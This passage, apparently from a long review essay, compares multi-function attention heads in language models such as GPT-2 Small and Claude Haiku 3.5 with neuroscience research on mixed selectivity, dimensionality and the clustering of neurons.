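Looking at features in this way also appears to reveal real differences between heads. The annotator mostly did not know which heads other researchers had labelled, but still recognised several known induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. The features also suggested a new distinction between the two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.1 seemed to need at least two matching tokens to perform induction, while head 5.5 needed only one.

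Kissane and colleagues tested this without SAEs. They found passages in ordinary text with matches longer than one token, then changed a token so that only one still matched. Two heads with the same label were doing different versions of the same job. Head 5.1's attention to the token predicted by induction fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

The team directly tested only one head, 10.2, for unrelated roles. Some of its top features concerned copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". Others concerned the random-looking characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/" in a web link. The team wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated the 12 heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating head 10.2 increased the model's loss the most on both tasks.

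This is good evidence of two jobs. The digit is already in the text but the characters of a new link are not, so it is hard to think of one operation that would cover both. However, the comparison covered only one layer and used artificial prompts. The results were messier when the team looked for the supposed behaviours of other heads in real web text. The team's first descriptions were often too broad, such as "succession" when the accurate description was "succession for integers".

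Wang and colleagues had called head 10.2 a backup name mover, which gives it a third label. Several other backup name movers also look quite different in the survey. The top features of head 10.6 concern official titles, and those of head 10.10 concern completing words from a capital letter. The team suggests that for some heads in the IOI circuit, their role in that circuit is not their main one.

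### The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5

Multi-role heads also occur in a commercial model, not only in GPT-2 Small, which is old and small. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for studying attention heads across a broad sample of text. The team used it to revisit an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had previously studied for its part in deciding where to break a line. The head attends from one line break to the one before it and helps work out how long the line is, so researchers called it a "line width head".

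In the broader sample, the head did two other things. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, a "1" and the remaining three digits, and the head attended from the second token back to the first, as from "776" to "1" in "1776". It also joined the parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Luger and colleagues found few examples that fit none of these three behaviours, although they did not give a percentage.

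A head may be performing the same operation in behaviours that look different to a person, because different tokens can produce similar vectors inside it. Luger and colleagues checked for this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the pairs of tokens that gave the largest output. They then plotted each set of vectors along its main directions and coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number just after a 1". The colours formed separate clusters in all three plots, even though the PCA did not use the rules.

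They treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, not a test. Two behaviours could differ along a high-variance direction that has no effect on the attention score, or only along directions that the plot leaves out. Even so, the clusters and the patterns in the tokens made them "fairly confident" that the head does several unrelated things.

The separate clusters matter most for the years and the long words, where they are evidence against a single job. Judging by the tokens alone, both could be examples of connecting a later piece of a split string to an earlier piece.

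Luger and colleagues put different years into the same sentence and found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits the years from 1987 to 1999 in the same way, so a general rule for joining pieces should cover them too. Neither the attention patterns nor a breakdown of individual examples into features had revealed this limit, and they do not explain it. Separating a head's jobs makes each one easier to describe, but the description can still be wrong for inputs nobody has tested.

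They chose this head because its behaviours separated so cleanly, and they call it about as clean an example as they have found. But they found it without much searching and expect there are more. Their other case studies gave different results. For a head involved in answering multiple-choice questions, the same plots showed one continuous cloud, and their best guess is that this head has a single function.

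Another head was harder to classify. It seemed to detect places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was in a different country. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. In ordinary text, some of the head's activity had nothing to do with places, and some involved places that all belonged to the same region. Luger and colleagues think they isolated part of what the head does with places, and that this part does not separate cleanly from the rest. This head is a problem for both views, because one label does not cover it and nobody has found a set of separate labels that does.

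### How common these heads are, and whether anyone has split one

None of this evidence shows what share of heads in current frontier models do several separable jobs. Head 1.4 belongs to a tiny model without MLPs, the survey covers a single model from 2019, and Luger and colleagues picked the line width head for its clarity. Larger models have more heads but also perform more tasks, so it is difficult to guess whether the share would be higher or lower. A wider count became easier in June, when Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that anyone could use the tool on more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. Somebody would still have to examine the heads and decide which of their behaviours are related.

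Also, no one has shown that the jobs of a real head, once separated, add up to the whole head. Luger and colleagues propose testing this directly by finding weights for three new heads that each perform one behaviour of the line width head and together reproduce its output.

Splitting the original head into three is harder than dividing up a matrix, because its behaviours share one set of attention weights and the new heads would each have their own. Each new head would also need to do nothing when its behaviour did not apply, perhaps by attending to a token from which it copies almost nothing.

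No one seems to have published such a split since *HeadVis* appeared in May 2026. The nearest attempt on individual heads is *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, September 2026). It used singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple terms ranked by strength. In the QK circuit, each term pairs one direction at the receiving position with one direction at the source. The researchers then used a language model to describe the kinds of text that activated the strongest directions in each head of Llama 3.2-1B.

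In head 25 of layer 11, one pair of directions responded to festivals and seasonal events, and another responded to places and to abbreviations such as "NY". The head attends from words like "pumpkin" to words like "Halloween". When Cho and colleagues set the strength of the festival pair to zero, this attention weakened, as expected.

This shows that one term of the sum affects one of the head's behaviours, but not that the terms are the head's jobs. Any matrix is the sum of its singular terms, so any head can be rebuilt from them, including one with a single function. Cho and colleagues also caution that a direction may have more than one meaning, and that automatic descriptions can look convincing even for random directions.

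In an earlier study, *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied the same decomposition to the IOI task and two others, searching for the smallest set of directions that would preserve a model's predictions. They report that name mover heads contain several subfunctions but describe these as overlapping, which fits less well with the idea that a head does several separate jobs.

Other researchers have split whole attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a layer with thousands of much simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the weights of a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that add up to the original weights. The researchers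 train the parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text.

In one layer of this model, Bushnaq and colleagues studied a head that fits the usual definition of a previous token head. On average, it gives the previous token only about 60% of its attention, and some of the rest goes to punctuation and line breaks. The two behaviours are separable in that they depend on different parts of the key weights, but they share one part of the query weights, which is active on nearly every token. Removing that shared part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. None of the query or key parts in the layer lay entirely within one head, so the jobs that Bushnaq and colleagues separated were not the jobs of a single head.

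## The case from neuroscience that mixed responses are useful

If attention heads have several functions because this saves parameters, mixing is a side effect of having too few heads. A group of neuroscientists argues that mixing is useful in itself in the brain. A neuron that receives signals from neurons with mixed responses can make distinctions that it could not make if all its inputs were specialized.

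The argument came from recordings in the prefrontal cortex, a region that animals need for flexible behaviour. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out that when a monkey trains on one demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part. If each neuron had a single function, two or three tasks would use up the region's neurons, so they conclude that neurons do more than one thing. This does not quite follow, because a neuron with one general function could take part in many tasks. Their main argument, which does not depend on this conclusion, is about what a population of mixed neurons makes possible.

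### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose an animal sees one of two stimuli in one of two contexts. Let $S$ stand for the stimulus and $C$ for the context, each either 0 or 1, and let $r_{10}$ be a neuron's firing rate when $S=1$ and $C=0$. Tye and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of selectivity with neurons like these:

| Selectivity | Firing rate | $r_{00}$ | $r_{01}$ | $r_{10}$ | $r_{11}$ | Interaction |
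|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | $1-S$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | $1-(S+C)/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | $1-S \cdot C$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The third neuron, like the one that fires only for vertical lines at high contrast, responds to a specific combination. Its rate drops only when $S$ and $C$ are both 1, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

The last column gives the interaction term, $r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}$. This is the effect of changing the stimulus in context 1, $r_{11} - r_{01}$, minus the effect of the same change in context 0, $r_{10} - r_{00}$. In a weighted sum, the stimulus has the same effect in both contexts, so the term is zero, and a nonzero term means that the mixing is nonlinear.

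Firing rates vary from trial to trial, so a small interaction may be noise. To check, researchers fit a regression that predicts the neuron's rate from $S$ and $C$, then add the product $S \cdot C$ as a third predictor. They count the neuron as nonlinear if the product clearly improves predictions for trials left out of the fit.

A neuron can mix its inputs nonlinearly without any special machinery. Suppose its firing rate is the sum of its inputs minus a threshold, or 0 if the sum is below the threshold. If the inputs are $S$ and $C$ and the threshold is 0, its rates in the four conditions are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is linear mixing. If the threshold is 1, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the neuron responds only to the combination.

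The classification also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron has linear mixed selectivity if the experimenter treats these as two variables, but pure selectivity if the experimenter uses the total amount of praise as a single variable. Both descriptions are correct, so calling a neuron "mixed" means little unless the variables are specified.

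### What nonlinear mixing adds

The case for mixing depends on what a linear readout can extract. A linear readout is a downstream neuron that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Fusi and colleagues chose this as a conservative standard, assuming that the brain can extract anything a linear readout can. Some information is harder to extract. The retina, for example, contains all the information an animal needs to recognise an object, but only a complicated circuit can extract it.

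Tye and colleagues give the example of a mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath, either banana ($C=0$) or strawberry ($C=1$). The first mouse then finds a banana ($S=0$) or a strawberry ($S=1$). The fruit is probably safe if the other mouse has just eaten the same kind, so the first mouse should eat it when $S$ and $C$ match.

There are four conditions, and a readout could fire or stay silent in each, which makes $2^4 = 16$ possible classifications. Suppose the readout receives input from two pure neurons whose rates are $S$ and $C$. On a graph of one rate against the other, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and the readout divides them with a straight line. It can make 14 of the 16 classifications:

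- It can fire always or never (2).
- It can single out one corner, or everything except one corner (8).
- It can separate one side of the square from the opposite side (4).

The two it cannot make are "fire if the fruits match" and "fire if they differ". The second is the exclusive-or problem, or XOR.

No choice of weights lets the readout fire for both matches and neither mismatch, because the two matches would need a higher total input than the two mismatches. If the weights are $w_S$ and $w_C$, the readout's inputs sum to 0 and $w_S + w_C$ in the two matching conditions, and to $w_S$ and $w_C$ in the other two, so both pairs have the same total. Adding more pure or linear mixed neurons would not help, because each has an interaction term of zero, which means that $r_{00} + r_{11} = r_{01} + r_{10}$.

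Now we add a third neuron with the rate $S \cdot C$, which fires only when the mouse has smelled strawberry and then finds one. We give the three neurons weights of 1, 1 and −2.

| Smell on breath | Fruit found | $S$ | $C$ | $S \cdot C$ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Banana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strawberry | Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Banana | Strawberry | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strawberry | Strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

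With a threshold of 0.5, the readout fires for the two mismatches. If every weight changes sign and the threshold becomes −0.5, it fires for the two matches, so all 16 classifications are now possible.

The new neuron lifts one corner of the square out of its plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron. A plane can separate any group of its corners from the rest. The neuron has raised the dimensionality of the activity patterns, which is the number of axes needed to specify their positions, from two to three. The number of classifications a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with dimensionality. With four conditions, only two classifications need the extra dimension, but as the number of conditions grows, such classifications become the majority.

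The neurons must also differ from one another, because a hundred copies of the $S \cdot C$ neuron would add no more dimensions than one. For two variables with $k$ possible values each, Fusi and colleagues calculate that pure neurons provide at most $2k-1$ dimensions, counting one for the readout's threshold. Diverse nonlinear mixed neurons can provide $k^2$, one for each condition. With ten values per variable, the maximum rises from 19 dimensions to 100.

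Linear mixing has no such advantage. It rotates the square but leaves it flat, so a linear readout can do exactly as much with it as with pure neurons. Tye and colleagues add that pure neurons use less energy, because firing rates cannot be negative. They also acknowledge that dedicated lines carry signals with less interference. Finding that a neuron mixes variables therefore does not show that the mixing is useful, because the argument holds only if the mixing is nonlinear and varies from neuron to neuron.

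### Recordings from monkeys remembering two objects

The main evidence that real neurons meet these conditions comes from a 2013 analysis by Fusi and colleagues. Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. The first was one of four objects and the second was one of the remaining three, so there were 12 possible sequences. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then judged whether a new sequence matched the one they had seen. In others, they had to look at the two objects in the order they had appeared. The two tasks and 12 sequences made 24 conditions.

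The team had recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Many of them clearly mixed variables nonlinearly. One, for example, responded to a particular object when it came first, and did so more strongly when the monkey was doing the recognition task.

The researchers first tested whether the population carried information that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss. A neuron counts as selective for task type if its average firing rate differs between the two types. They removed this selectivity by adding noise that made each neuron's average rate the same for both types but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still tell which task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy began at chance and rose during the trial, as the monkey had more to remember. The researchers got similar results for the identities of the two objects.

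The mouse example shows how this is possible. Suppose one neuron fires when $S$ and $C$ match, and another fires when $C=1$. Neither neuron fires more, on average, for one value of $S$ than for the other, but together they determine $S$. If both fire, for instance, $S$ must be 1. A weighted sum of their responses could not extract $S$, however, so finding information in a population does not show that a linear readout could use it.

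To test that, the team estimated how many yes/no classifications of the 24 conditions a linear readout could make. The dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of that number, and it cannot exceed the number of conditions. The team trained readouts on some trials and tested them on others, because noise can push activity patterns off a plane and make the dimensionality look higher than it is.

| Population | Estimated dimensions | Possible classifications |
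|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, enlarged by resampling | 24 | $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million |
| Simulated pure neurons | Fewer than 8 | Fewer than $2^8$, or 256 |

The design of the task limits pure neurons to eight dimensions. The two objects contribute at most three dimensions each, because each can take four values, and the type of task and the threshold add one each. The dimensionality of the recordings exceeded this limit and was about as high as the task allowed.

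A population in which each neuron fired in just one of the 24 conditions could also have reached 24 dimensions. A readout could then make any classification by adding up the responses of the right neurons, and each neuron would have a simple label. The team checked for this and found that the neurons responded to too many conditions to fit that description, and that the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

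The figure of 24 comes from a larger population than the team recorded. The researchers created additional neurons by taking a real neuron's responses and shuffling the names of the objects, so that its response to object A might become the new neuron's response to object B. This assumes that the brain treats no object specially, so that for each neuron tuned to A there is likely to be a similar one tuned to B. The researchers checked that the procedure did not create extra dimensions. They also combined neurons from different sessions as though they had been recorded at the same time. This leaves out correlations between neurons, but their absence did not seem to affect decoding.

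The last test compared correct and error trials in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons that had enough error trials to analyse. The dimensionality was close to 12 when the monkeys answered correctly and significantly lower when they did not. A decoder could still identify both objects on the error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the team subtracted the linear part of each neuron's response, but almost vanished when it subtracted the nonlinear part.

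This suggests that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixing to answer correctly, but the evidence is only correlational. The researchers ruled out several other explanations, including differences in average firing rate and in the variability of single neurons, but they did not change the dimensionality to see whether errors increased. A lapse of concentration could disrupt the mixing and separately cause the error. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020), which favours the theory, still describes the link between mixed selectivity and behaviour as "putative".

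Other recordings suggest that strong nonlinear mixing may be less common than this experiment implies. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* (2022) found "only limited nonlinear selectivity" in both areas it compared, though more in the prefrontal one. This challenges the theory but does not refute it, because weak nonlinear responses in many neurons can together make the population's activity high-dimensional.

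### The cost to generalisation

A readout that can separate all the conditions may not generalize to a condition it wasn't trained on. Suppose a readout is trained to report the context using only trials with stimulus 0. If its inputs are two pure neurons, one for stimulus and one for context, it puts all its weight on the context neuron and works equally well for stimulus 1. If each condition instead produces a random pattern across many neurons, training on stimulus 0 doesn't help the readout report the context for stimulus 1.

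Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this into a measurement. They train a linear decoder to report a variable in some conditions and test it in conditions that they left out of the training. If it does better than it would with randomly placed patterns, they say that the population represents the variable in an abstract format. They compare several ways in which the patterns for four conditions could be arranged, which differ as follows when there is little noise:

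| Arrangement of the four patterns | Classifications open to a linear readout | Variables that generalise |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 16 | None |
| One tight cluster for each context | 4 | Context |
| Square | 14 | Stimulus and context |
| Slightly bent square | 16 | Stimulus and context |

The bent square shows that flexibility need not prevent generalisation. Suppose the mouse's third neuron has the rate $g \, S \cdot C$, where $g$ is its strength. A readout learns to report $C$ from the two conditions with $S=1$, where the three neurons' rates are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, g)$. If its boundary is halfway between them, its weights are $(0, 1, g)$ and its threshold is $(1+g^2)/2$. For the two conditions with $S=0$, which it was not trained on, its weighted sums are 0 and 1. The threshold lies between these sums when $g$ is less than 1, so the readout classifies both conditions correctly.

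Without noise, any $g$ above zero is enough to solve XOR. But when $g$ is small, the gap between the matching and mismatching patterns is only about $g/2$, compared with at least 1 for either variable alone. A weak nonlinear response therefore preserves generalisation but makes the XOR classification vulnerable to noise.

Bernardi and colleagues looked for such arrangements in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image switched without warning. The monkeys learned that the rules came in two sets, or contexts. Once they saw that the rule for one image had changed, they usually responded correctly to the others on the first attempt.

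The team recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. The task had eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Just before a new image appeared, a linear decoder could make most of these divisions from the neurons' activity, with an average accuracy of 70% to 75%, depending on the area, compared with 50% by chance. Very few of the 35 generalised to new conditions, but context and the value of the previous trial's outcome did in all three areas. The team also simulated a population that generalised as well as the real one but had a perfectly separate direction for each variable, and it supported fewer divisions. The real patterns therefore occupied more dimensions than the simulated ones, as the corners of a square do when it is bent rather than flat.

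The arrangement changed within a fraction of a second. After an image appeared, a decoder could still identify the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but the decoder no longer generalised. The monkey had to combine image and context at that point to choose a response, so nonlinear mixing should be most useful then. Bernardi and colleagues think this mixing may explain the change, but they recorded too few neurons to test the idea.

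They also found that generalisation for context was worse before incorrect responses than before correct ones in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale where chance is 0.5. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, which they take as a sign that the format of the information matters and not just its presence. However, decoding accuracy still fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, which is not much less, and its measurements were noisier. Together with the 2013 results, this shows that errors accompany a loss of dimensionality in one task and a loss of generalisation in another, but not that correct behaviour generally requires high dimensionality.

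A more recent experiment suggests that the best arrangement depends on how much the animal has learned. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned an XOR rule from scratch. A blue square or a green diamond meant a reward, while a blue diamond or a green square meant none. At first, a decoder could read out colour, shape and the rewarded combination, and the neurons' preferences looked like random mixtures. Over training, information about the rewarded combination did not decline, but information about colour, shape and the shape's width, which never affected the reward, did. The dimensionality fell, and the neurons' preferences moved towards responding mainly to the combination.

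When the team introduced new colours and shapes under the same rule, the population came to represent them along the same axis as the old ones. This supports a compromise in which random mixing helps while an animal learns which variables matter, and a simpler arrangement takes over afterwards. However, the monkeys practised only one kind of task, and an animal that had to keep switching between tasks might have more reason to retain random mixing.

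Like the praise neuron, a neuron that responds only to the rewarded combinations can be described in two ways. It mixes colour and shape nonlinearly, but it has pure selectivity for expected reward.

The balance between discrimination and generalisation also depends on how sparse the responses are, meaning how few conditions each neuron responds to. A neuron with a high threshold may respond to just one combination of inputs. It separates that combination well from similar ones, but a readout that relies on it learns nothing about the others. A neuron with a lower threshold responds to more combinations, so more of what the readout learns carries over. Tye and colleagues report that sparseness differs between brain areas. Most hippocampal neurons are silent at any moment, though they still mix variables such as position and speed. A cue that predicts a shock activates 10% to 15% of neurons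 in the amygdala, compared with 30% to 40% in the prefrontal cortex.

A brain also could not mix all variables together. Twenty yes/no variables have 1,048,576 combinations, and a population would need about that many neurons to reach the maximum dimensionality. If the variables are split between two tasks, ten for each, 2,048 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals select which variables to mix at a given time. They also note that a network trained for a single task may need only a few specific mixtures. High dimensionality is most valuable when a population must support many tasks or when the upcoming task is not yet known.

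### Why labels for single neurons can mislead

Neuroscientists who hold this view conclude that populations of neurons are the right thing to study. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself". For example, the nonlinear neuron in the first table fires at the same rate in three of the four conditions. That rate rules out only the fourth, and a readout needs other neurons to tell the remaining three apart.

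In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) describe the choice between analysing single neurons and analysing the population using a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition. A researcher who labels neurons summarises the rows. A downstream neuron receives a column, which is the activity of the whole population in one condition. Both approaches use the same numbers, but a change in activity that greatly changes the labels may not affect the downstream readout.

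For instance, two neurons with rates $S + C$ and $1 + S - C$ could replace the pure neurons $S$ and $C$. Anyone labelling the new neurons would call both mixed. But the four conditions still form a square, rotated by 45 degrees and slightly larger, so a linear readout can make the same 14 classifications.

Labels can also hide a difference that matters to a readout. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the linear part of a neuron's response often dominates. A researcher who examines neurons one by one may reasonably describe each as linear and ignore the small nonlinear remainder. Across the population, those remainders can supply the extra dimensions that make XOR solvable. How well the population generalises depends partly on how the remainders are correlated between neurons, and a description of a single neuron cannot capture those correlations.

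This is an argument against relying on labels alone, but neurons may still fall into natural types. Ostojic and Fusi treat random mixtures and pure selectivity as two ends of a continuum. In between, neurons may form groups that share a characteristic mixture of variables, and a label for such a group could be informative even though none of its neurons is purely selective. To find these groups, they recommend plotting each neuron by how strongly it responds to each variable, then testing whether the points form clusters or a single round cloud.

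## How common specialised neurons are in the brain

A population is categorical if its neurons fall into distinct groups by response profile. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) call a population category-free if its neurons form one continuous cloud instead. The clustering test that Ostojic and Fusi recommend can distinguish the two, but it does not show whether the neurons are mixed, because a categorical population can consist entirely of mixed neurons and a category-free one can contain a few neurons that happen to respond to only one variable.

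Researchers have found distinct groups of neurons in some brain areas but not in others, and they sometimes disagree about the same area. The recordings therefore don't support the general claim that single neurons have no functions of their own, though people sometimes cite mixed selectivity as if neuroscience had settled this.

### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

*Rarely categorical and highly separable*, published in *Nature* in 2026, applied such a test across much of the mouse cortex. Its preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024), analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions, which an international group of laboratories had recorded while mice performed one task. A visual stimulus appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn a drop of water. The stimulus appeared on the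 left 80% of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80% of the time in others, so the mouse could learn which side to expect.

For each neuron, the team fitted a regression that predicted its activity from eight variables:

- the type of block
- the side and contrast of the stimulus
- the mouse's choice and whether it earned the reward
- the movement of the wheel, the movement of the whiskers, and licking

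The regression gave each variable a coefficient at every moment of the trial. Summing these coefficients over time produced eight numbers, called the neuron's selectivity profile. These numbers are the neuron's coordinates in an eight-dimensional space.

The researchers then used a standard algorithm to sort each region's points into groups, and scored how much closer each neuron was to its own group than to the nearest other one. A high score doesn't prove that the groups are real, because the algorithm divides any cloud of points into groups, and a long thin cloud can score well. So they generated random data from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same number of neurons, the same averages and the same correlations between variables. They counted a region as categorical only if its score was clearly higher than the random data's scores.

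This precaution mattered in one prefrontal region, where the matched random data scored just as well as the real data. When the researchers sorted the neurons there, they seemed to find one group for whisker movement and another for a combination of stimulus side and choice.

The test covered only regions with at least 50 usable neurons, which were fewer than half of the 43 regions. Three passed: the primary visual area, the primary auditory area and one of several primary areas for touch. Scores tended to fall from regions near the senses to regions involved in cognition (rank correlation −0.63).

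Next, the team pooled neurons from neighbouring regions that had failed the test individually.

| Neurons tested together | More grouped than matched random data? |
|---|---|
| Primary visual area | Yes |
| Primary auditory area | Yes |
| One primary touch area | Yes |
| Each other region tested | No |
| Somatomotor regions, pooled | Yes |
| Prefrontal regions, pooled | No |
| All regions that failed individually, pooled | Yes |

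Neurons pooled from several brain regions can form groups even if the neurons within each region do not, because each region's neurons may form a cloud in a slightly different place. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the *Nature* paper, Posani compares this to a map of voters that shows clear blocs from a distance but a mixture of opinions within any one neighbourhood.

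Even in the three categorical regions, neurons did not have simple functions. Posani and colleagues removed one variable at a time and measured how much the score fell, to find which variables the grouping depended on. In the primary visual area, the most important variables were the type of block, whisker movement, contrast and choice, and only contrast is a property of the image. In the primary auditory area, they were reward and whisker movement. The groups in these regions were also not well separated, and the neurons within a group differed from one another.

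### What the selectivity profiles leave out

The regression explained on average only 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity on trials it had not been fitted to, compared with about 10% for predictions from the neuron's average activity in each task condition. The figure is low partly because the regression had to predict activity in steps of a hundredth of a second, and neurons fire irregularly on that scale. But some of the unexplained activity may reflect variables the regression left out. The team omitted paw movements and pupil size, for instance, because many sessions lacked the data. Neurons that look alike across the eight included variables might differ on one that was left out.

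However, the profiles are not arbitrary. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* applied the same kind of regression to recordings from several laboratories and found the coefficients reproducible. Posani and colleagues excluded neurons for which the regression gave little or no improvement, and their results held when they changed the cutoff.

More basically, the test looks for groups of neurons and does not count specialists. A region fails the test if its neurons form one cloud, however many of them lie close to a single axis. The announcement's message that "most neurons are generalists" is a claim about individual neurons, so it needs evidence of how many variables each neuron responds to, as well as evidence that groups are absent.

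The regression also treats the effects of the eight variables as additive. A spread of mixed profiles is therefore compatible with linear mixing, which gives a linear readout no advantage over pure neurons. The researchers needed a different measurement to find out what a readout could do.

### Populations can be both grouped and flexible

They chose four variables that occurred in every combination: stimulus side, contrast, type of block and whisker movement. Each had two values, which made 16 conditions. Not every region distinguishes all 16, so the team merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart. The number left ranged from 5 in a touch area for the nose to 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

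The team then divided each region's remaining conditions into two sets in 200 random ways and trained a linear readout to tell the sets apart. The shattering dimensionality is the share of these divisions on which the readout succeeds. It was about 0.9 or higher in almost every region, including the primary visual area, where the neurons do form groups.

Perfect groups would make this impossible. Identical neurons add no more dimensions than a single one, so $k$ groups could supply at most $k$ dimensions. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the neurons in a group differ. They used another measure, the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the activity patterns spread evenly. If the groups have random positions, its maximum is

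$$\mathrm{PR}_{\max} = \frac{M\,k(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1+M+k(1+\sigma^2)^2},$$

where $M$ is the number of conditions and $\sigma$ is the spread within groups relative to the spread between them. With 16 conditions and four groups of identical neurons ($\sigma = 0$), the maximum is 3.0. If the neurons within a group differ as much as the groups do ($\sigma = 1$), it rises to 7.8. The formula predicted the measured values fairly well across regions, with a correlation of 0.72.

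A researcher could therefore label the groups in a region correctly and still miss much of the information a readout can use, because part of it lies in the differences between neurons with the same label. High flexibility is also not evidence that a region lacks groups.

The figure of 0.9 has two limits. Each region was tested only on the conditions it could already distinguish, so 0.9 means much less in a region with 5 conditions than in one with 16. A readout also counted as successful if it was right on 65% of trials, when guessing would give 50%, so it could succeed without separating the two groups completely. In the mouse-and-fruit example, two pure neurons cannot solve XOR, but a readout can still get three of the four conditions right, and that 75% is above the threshold. The result therefore shows that a simple readout can extract something useful about almost any division of the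 conditions, but not that the patterns have as many dimensions as possible. "Highly separable", in the title of the *Nature* version, describes the measurement better than the preprint's "always high-dimensional".

### Groups in the frontal cortex

Evidence for groups outside the sensory areas comes from a part of the mouse frontal cortex that is necessary for directed licking. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) studied mice that felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.3 seconds and then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. They recorded 9,626 neurons from 73 mice and compared them with a second set of 10,420 neurons from 29 mice that performed the task with a longer delay.

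Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons into 94 groups by the time course of their firing. Other clustering methods recovered 59 of these groups, which contained 74.2% of the neurons. When they analysed the second set separately, they found 86 groups, and groups that matched across the two sets contained similar shares of the neurons. Clustering algorithms always produce groups, but they would not automatically produce the same ones in different animals.

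The researchers also found that the activity of neurons in the same group tended to rise and fall together from trial to trial, even before each trial began. This is evidence that a group is a real subnetwork rather than a set of neurons that happen to look alike in one analysis.

Stimulus, choice and action depended on largely separate sets of neurons, although the sets overlapped. But neurons that signalled the coming choice also carried a signal that built up during the delay, regardless of which way the mouse was going to lick.

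Yang and colleagues defined these populations by their responses and then traced three inputs to them, from the thalamus (a structure deep in the brain that sends signals to the cortex), from the touch areas and from the same region in the other hemisphere. Each input reached every population, though with different strengths. The neurons' responses to the task depended more on the thalamus than on the two cortical inputs, so the thalamus may drive the populations. But a neuron's thalamic input does not determine which population it belongs to, although the paper's title might suggest that it does.

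Other researchers have defined populations by anatomy from the start. Yang and colleagues cite studies that sort frontal neurons by the brain region they send signals to and find different information in neurons with different targets. Membership in such a population does not depend on which variables an experimenter measures. A neuron that projects to the thalamus does so in every task, although the information it signals may change.

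The region that Yang and colleagues studied lies within the secondary motor cortex, which did not pass the test in the 43-region study. One possible reason is the number of neurons. A sample of 50 was enough for inclusion in that study but could not reveal 94 groups, and Yang and colleagues note that they had to combine data from several mice to cover the full range of profiles. The tasks also differed. The time courses probably matter less, because Posani and colleagues repeated their analysis with profiles that varied over time and again found that grouping declined from sensory to cognitive regions.

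Neurons' responses can be non-random without falling into separate groups. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* describes neurons in the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex during a task with two successive stimuli. The researchers summarised each neuron by its responses in four types of trial and four periods of the trial. In both areas, the distribution of these profiles differed clearly from the matched bell-shaped distribution that random mixing would produce. Simple models of random mixing are therefore wrong about these neurons. But in a large sample, even a slight departure from the bell shape is enough to fail the test. On its own, this result supports structured mixing but not a set of specialised neurons.

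### Disagreement about one region

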